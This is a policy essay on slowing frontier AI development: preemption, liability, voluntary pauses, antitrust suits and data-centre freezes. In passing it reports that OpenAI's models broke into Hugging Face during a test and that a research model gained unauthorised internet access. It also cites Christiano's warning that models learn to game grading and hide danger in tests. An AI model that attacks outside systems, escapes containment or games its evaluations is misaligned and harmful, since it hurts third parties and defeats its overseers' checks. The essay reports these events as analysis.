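The cost of differing state rules is a reason to want one national rule rather than none. That cost is also small for the largest developers as long as the three frontier laws stay so similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, would let Congress override states on ordinary questions such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety, but not on frontier models. This is nearly the reverse of the White House framework, which keeps state child-safety laws and overrides state laws on AI development.

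Developers understand their models better than any legislator does, and AI can advance enough within months to make a rule outdated, as may be happening with the 10^26-operation threshold. Amodei wants more regulation, but he made a similar point about speed in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Sacks concludes that safety is up to the developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

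But developers do not always know what their models are doing. OpenAI learned that its models had broken into Hugging Face only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Developers may also have reasons not to act on what they know.

Amodei's answer is to have independent evaluators work inside the companies. In September he committed Anthropic to giving them roughly the access that employees have, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Sacks questioned the independence of METR, the group Amodei gave as an example. If Sacks is right, the remedy might be for a government agency to choose or license the evaluators, which would mean more regulation.

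According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks also argues that product liability and market pressure already discipline developers. Constantin notes that the European Union has chosen liability too. From 9 December 2026, its rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a maker can owe damages for a defect even if it was careful. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.

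Reputation probably has some effect on companies' safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he said, the other companies almost always became much more interested in that practice. He was describing his own company's influence, but the account is plausible because companies compete for scarce recruits.

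Liability works less well for very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer expects to pay at most $1 billion. A $2 billion safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $2.5 billion of expected damage but save the developer at most $500 million. A developer that cared only about money would not buy it.

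Amodei therefore wants regulation as well as liability. In the passage Mowshowitz quoted, Amodei added that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued.

### The case against it

**Harm to outsiders.** Most of the people whom a frontier model could hurt never chose to take the risk. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in the test that led OpenAI's models to attack it. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI with human feedback, warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, according to Forbes Australia. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A dangerous model might then look safe in its developer's own tests.

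Sacks told CBS News that such fears were "becoming a panic". Researchers who take AI seriously but expect its effects to arrive slowly make a more substantial objection. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of social transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI capabilities. AI may find drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Two of the three had compared AI to electricity and the internet in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. In their tests, AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

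If they are right, whether hospitals, banks and software maintainers are ready for a model matters more than whether a developer trains it in November or January. They call resilience the most neglected defence. But their view does not support leaving everything to companies, because they want a broad set of defences and accept that slowing down can gain valuable time.

Slow institutions also protect people less against attacks than against other kinds of change. A hospital must approve a new drug before it affects patients, but a hacker can use a model against the hospital without anyone's approval. Kapoor and colleagues see AI improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers, with a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. Breaking into a computer is mostly a checkable task. Their account is therefore compatible with cyberattacks getting worse quickly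 while most of the economy changes slowly.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. It said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

If two equally advanced developers both spend three extra months on safety, they stay level. If only one does, it falls three months behind in a field where, by Amodei's account, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it may lose customers and researchers to the other. Each developer therefore has a reason to hurry whatever the other does, even if each would prefer that both took the extra three months.

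Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, and that they could agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want it. But a leading company acting alone can delay only for about the length of its lead before a less cautious rival overtakes it. After that, its restraint may no longer slow frontier development.

Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, doubts that the leading company should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company went public in November, so its managers now also answer to outside shareholders. Amodei may be sincere, but he decides how cautious Anthropic should be and has a great deal to gain from speed.

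To check a company's judgement, a government would need evidence that the company holds. For example, outsiders cannot easily tell when Anthropic would otherwise have started its delayed run or how it used the time. Lifland supports letting the government block both the release and the internal use of dangerous models. He expects "many huge problems" with this power, because the science of risk assessment is immature and officials would have to make contested judgements, but he still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities on the public's behalf. Amodei also supports the power, with a defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The government followed no such process when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

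If Congress or the courts removed the state frontier laws and put nothing in their place, companies would be bound only by general laws and their own promises. Amodei opposed the 2025 moratorium for this reason. The argument is strong against a similar moratorium and against lawsuits that would strike down SB 53 before a federal law exists. It is much weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would replace the state rules it removes, though possibly after a gap.

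### What companies did in 2026

Frontier developers slowed down voluntarily at least three times in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported at the time. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed with no live internet access for frontier training and with a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

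On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The delay did not follow an incident; Amodei wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

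Anthropic also began an experiment in which, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Forecasters have estimated how much these measures would delay various milestones.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
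| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and he thought his estimate for the six-week delay was slightly too low. The last two rows come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). That paper uses the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so it does not independently confirm his figures.

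The six-week delay has so little effect mainly because other research continues. Anthropic can use the idle chips for experiments, and the delayed run can include six more weeks of improvements. The model will be late, but probably better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

A waiting period has more effect because it slows each model's contribution to building the next, and the delays accumulate over several models. But the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining a year would require a wait of nearly six months on every model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

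The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thought the offer far too small. He had earlier compared frontier development to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumed six more generations of Claude, a number he considered optimistic, and calculated that the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

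These estimates measure only delay, and Amodei also wanted better safety work. Six weeks spent securing a model's weights could prevent a theft, even if the model reached a given capability only three days later. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may slow the company more than the late run does. Under the previous section's formula for research labour and computing, moving 10% of capabilities researchers to safety would slow software progress by about 6%.

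The year's record partly supports both sides. Companies paused without a law requiring it, and Anthropic did so without an accident. But OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days and came after its containment had failed. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Amodei's calls to slow down with METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up. Company discretion has produced some extra care, but so far it has hardly slowed frontier development.

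### The antitrust suit and the waiver

If rivalry is the main obstacle to slowing down, the companies could agree to slow down together. But American antitrust law restricts such agreements between competitors.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, responded favourably the same day. Six days later four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026). They allege that the four companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduced the value of their subscriptions. They also cite the employees' statement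 from July.

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* object to companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, which they call a "shortcut". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their case relies on the companies' public statements and on the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

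The plaintiffs would have to prove three things.

1. The companies made an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough by itself. Public replies to an essay go a little further than that, but to support a proposal is not to promise to carry it out. Altman's reply said only that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety assurances.
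2. The agreement was unreasonable. Here the companies could be in trouble, because safety may not count as a defence. In 1978 a society of engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court held that only Congress could make an exception to competition on such grounds.
3. The agreement harmed subscribers. This looks difficult to prove, because the companies kept releasing better models after September.

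Anthropic's six-week delay probably does not help the plaintiffs, because the company says it acted alone. If OpenAI and Google announced similar delays soon afterwards, the plaintiffs could argue that the companies were carrying out an agreement.

Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

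The administration opposed an exemption, calling it "moat-digging", an attempt by leading companies to keep out rivals. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Sacks told the companies to stop asking for an exemption "so you can form a cartel". In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust shield at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

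The two requests are less contradictory than Ferguson suggests. A company that wants everyone to slow down could reasonably prefer a law and want permission to coordinate until there is one. A law would also solve the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same legal limit have not conspired. But an exemption that allowed a few leading companies to decide how much to produce would be open to abuse, and customers could not easily tell a safety limit from an ordinary cartel.

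The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of their joint safety work. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for this work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts who answered a question on the subject in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Sharing a method for detecting deception in models is much easier to defend than agreeing not to train a larger model before a set date. Agreements on pace are the most suspect under antitrust law, so they have the greatest need for legal protection.

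The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to sue over a plan, but private plaintiffs, like those in *Buist*, could still sue. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The president could also try to use the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. Trump seems unlikely to do this. He has rejected calls for regulation and said that strong rules would drive the companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

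### Slowing AI by limiting data centres

Another approach is to slow every developer at once by limiting their access to computing power. The national freeze that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have proposed would do this, and it is aimed at the dangers of AI itself. Most supporters of state and local freezes are more concerned about water, noise and electricity bills, so any slowing of AI would be a side effect.

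The AI Futures Project has a more targeted proposal. It wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and Lifland favours caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research and development.

Both ideas have practical appeal because a large data centre is visible from space and takes a year or more to build, whereas nobody outside a company can see a better algorithm. A freeze also avoids the rivalry problem within the United States, because no American developer could build while the others waited.

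A freeze would work slowly, as a rough calculation shows.

1. Sites already under construction would presumably go ahead. The largest take up to about three and a half years to build, so new capacity would keep opening for some time.
2. Once those sites were finished, electrical capacity would stop growing, but companies could still replace old chips with better ones. At the largest sites, better hardware accounts for growth of about 1.4 times a year and added power for about 2.3 times.
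3. After a year without new power, a developer would have about 2.3 times less computing capacity than it had planned.
4. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, the developer would be a little over three months behind. Each further year would add about the same again.

Slower experiments would probably lengthen the delay from a one-year freeze, but even on generous assumptions it would be much less than a year. Existing sites would also be big enough to train many frontier models, and a developer short of chips could move some from serving customers to training.

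The usual objection to a national freeze is that developers, with nowhere to build in the United States, would build abroad. Only some construction would move at first, because few other countries could quickly supply enough power. Washington could limit the move further by refusing export licences for advanced chips, most of which American companies design, though this would be an abrupt change for an administration that promotes exports of American AI. Refusing licences also would not stop China from building with its own chips, so the American lead would shrink unless China agreed to a similar limit.

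A freeze would also block data centres that serve hospitals and banks, because they need the same permits as those that train frontier models. Companies that already own large sites would keep them, while new competitors could not build any, so a freeze might protect incumbents from competition more than the antitrust exemption that the administration refused would have. When the freeze ended, developers could combine new sites with the algorithms they had found in the meantime, and capabilities might then grow faster than they would have without a freeze.

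Caps on research computing would avoid some of these problems, because companies could keep building data centres and serving customers. But inspectors would have to distinguish chips running experiments from chips serving customers, and a company would gain by mislabelling its research. Inspectors would need access to the company's internal systems, much like the access Anthropic has already given embedded evaluators.
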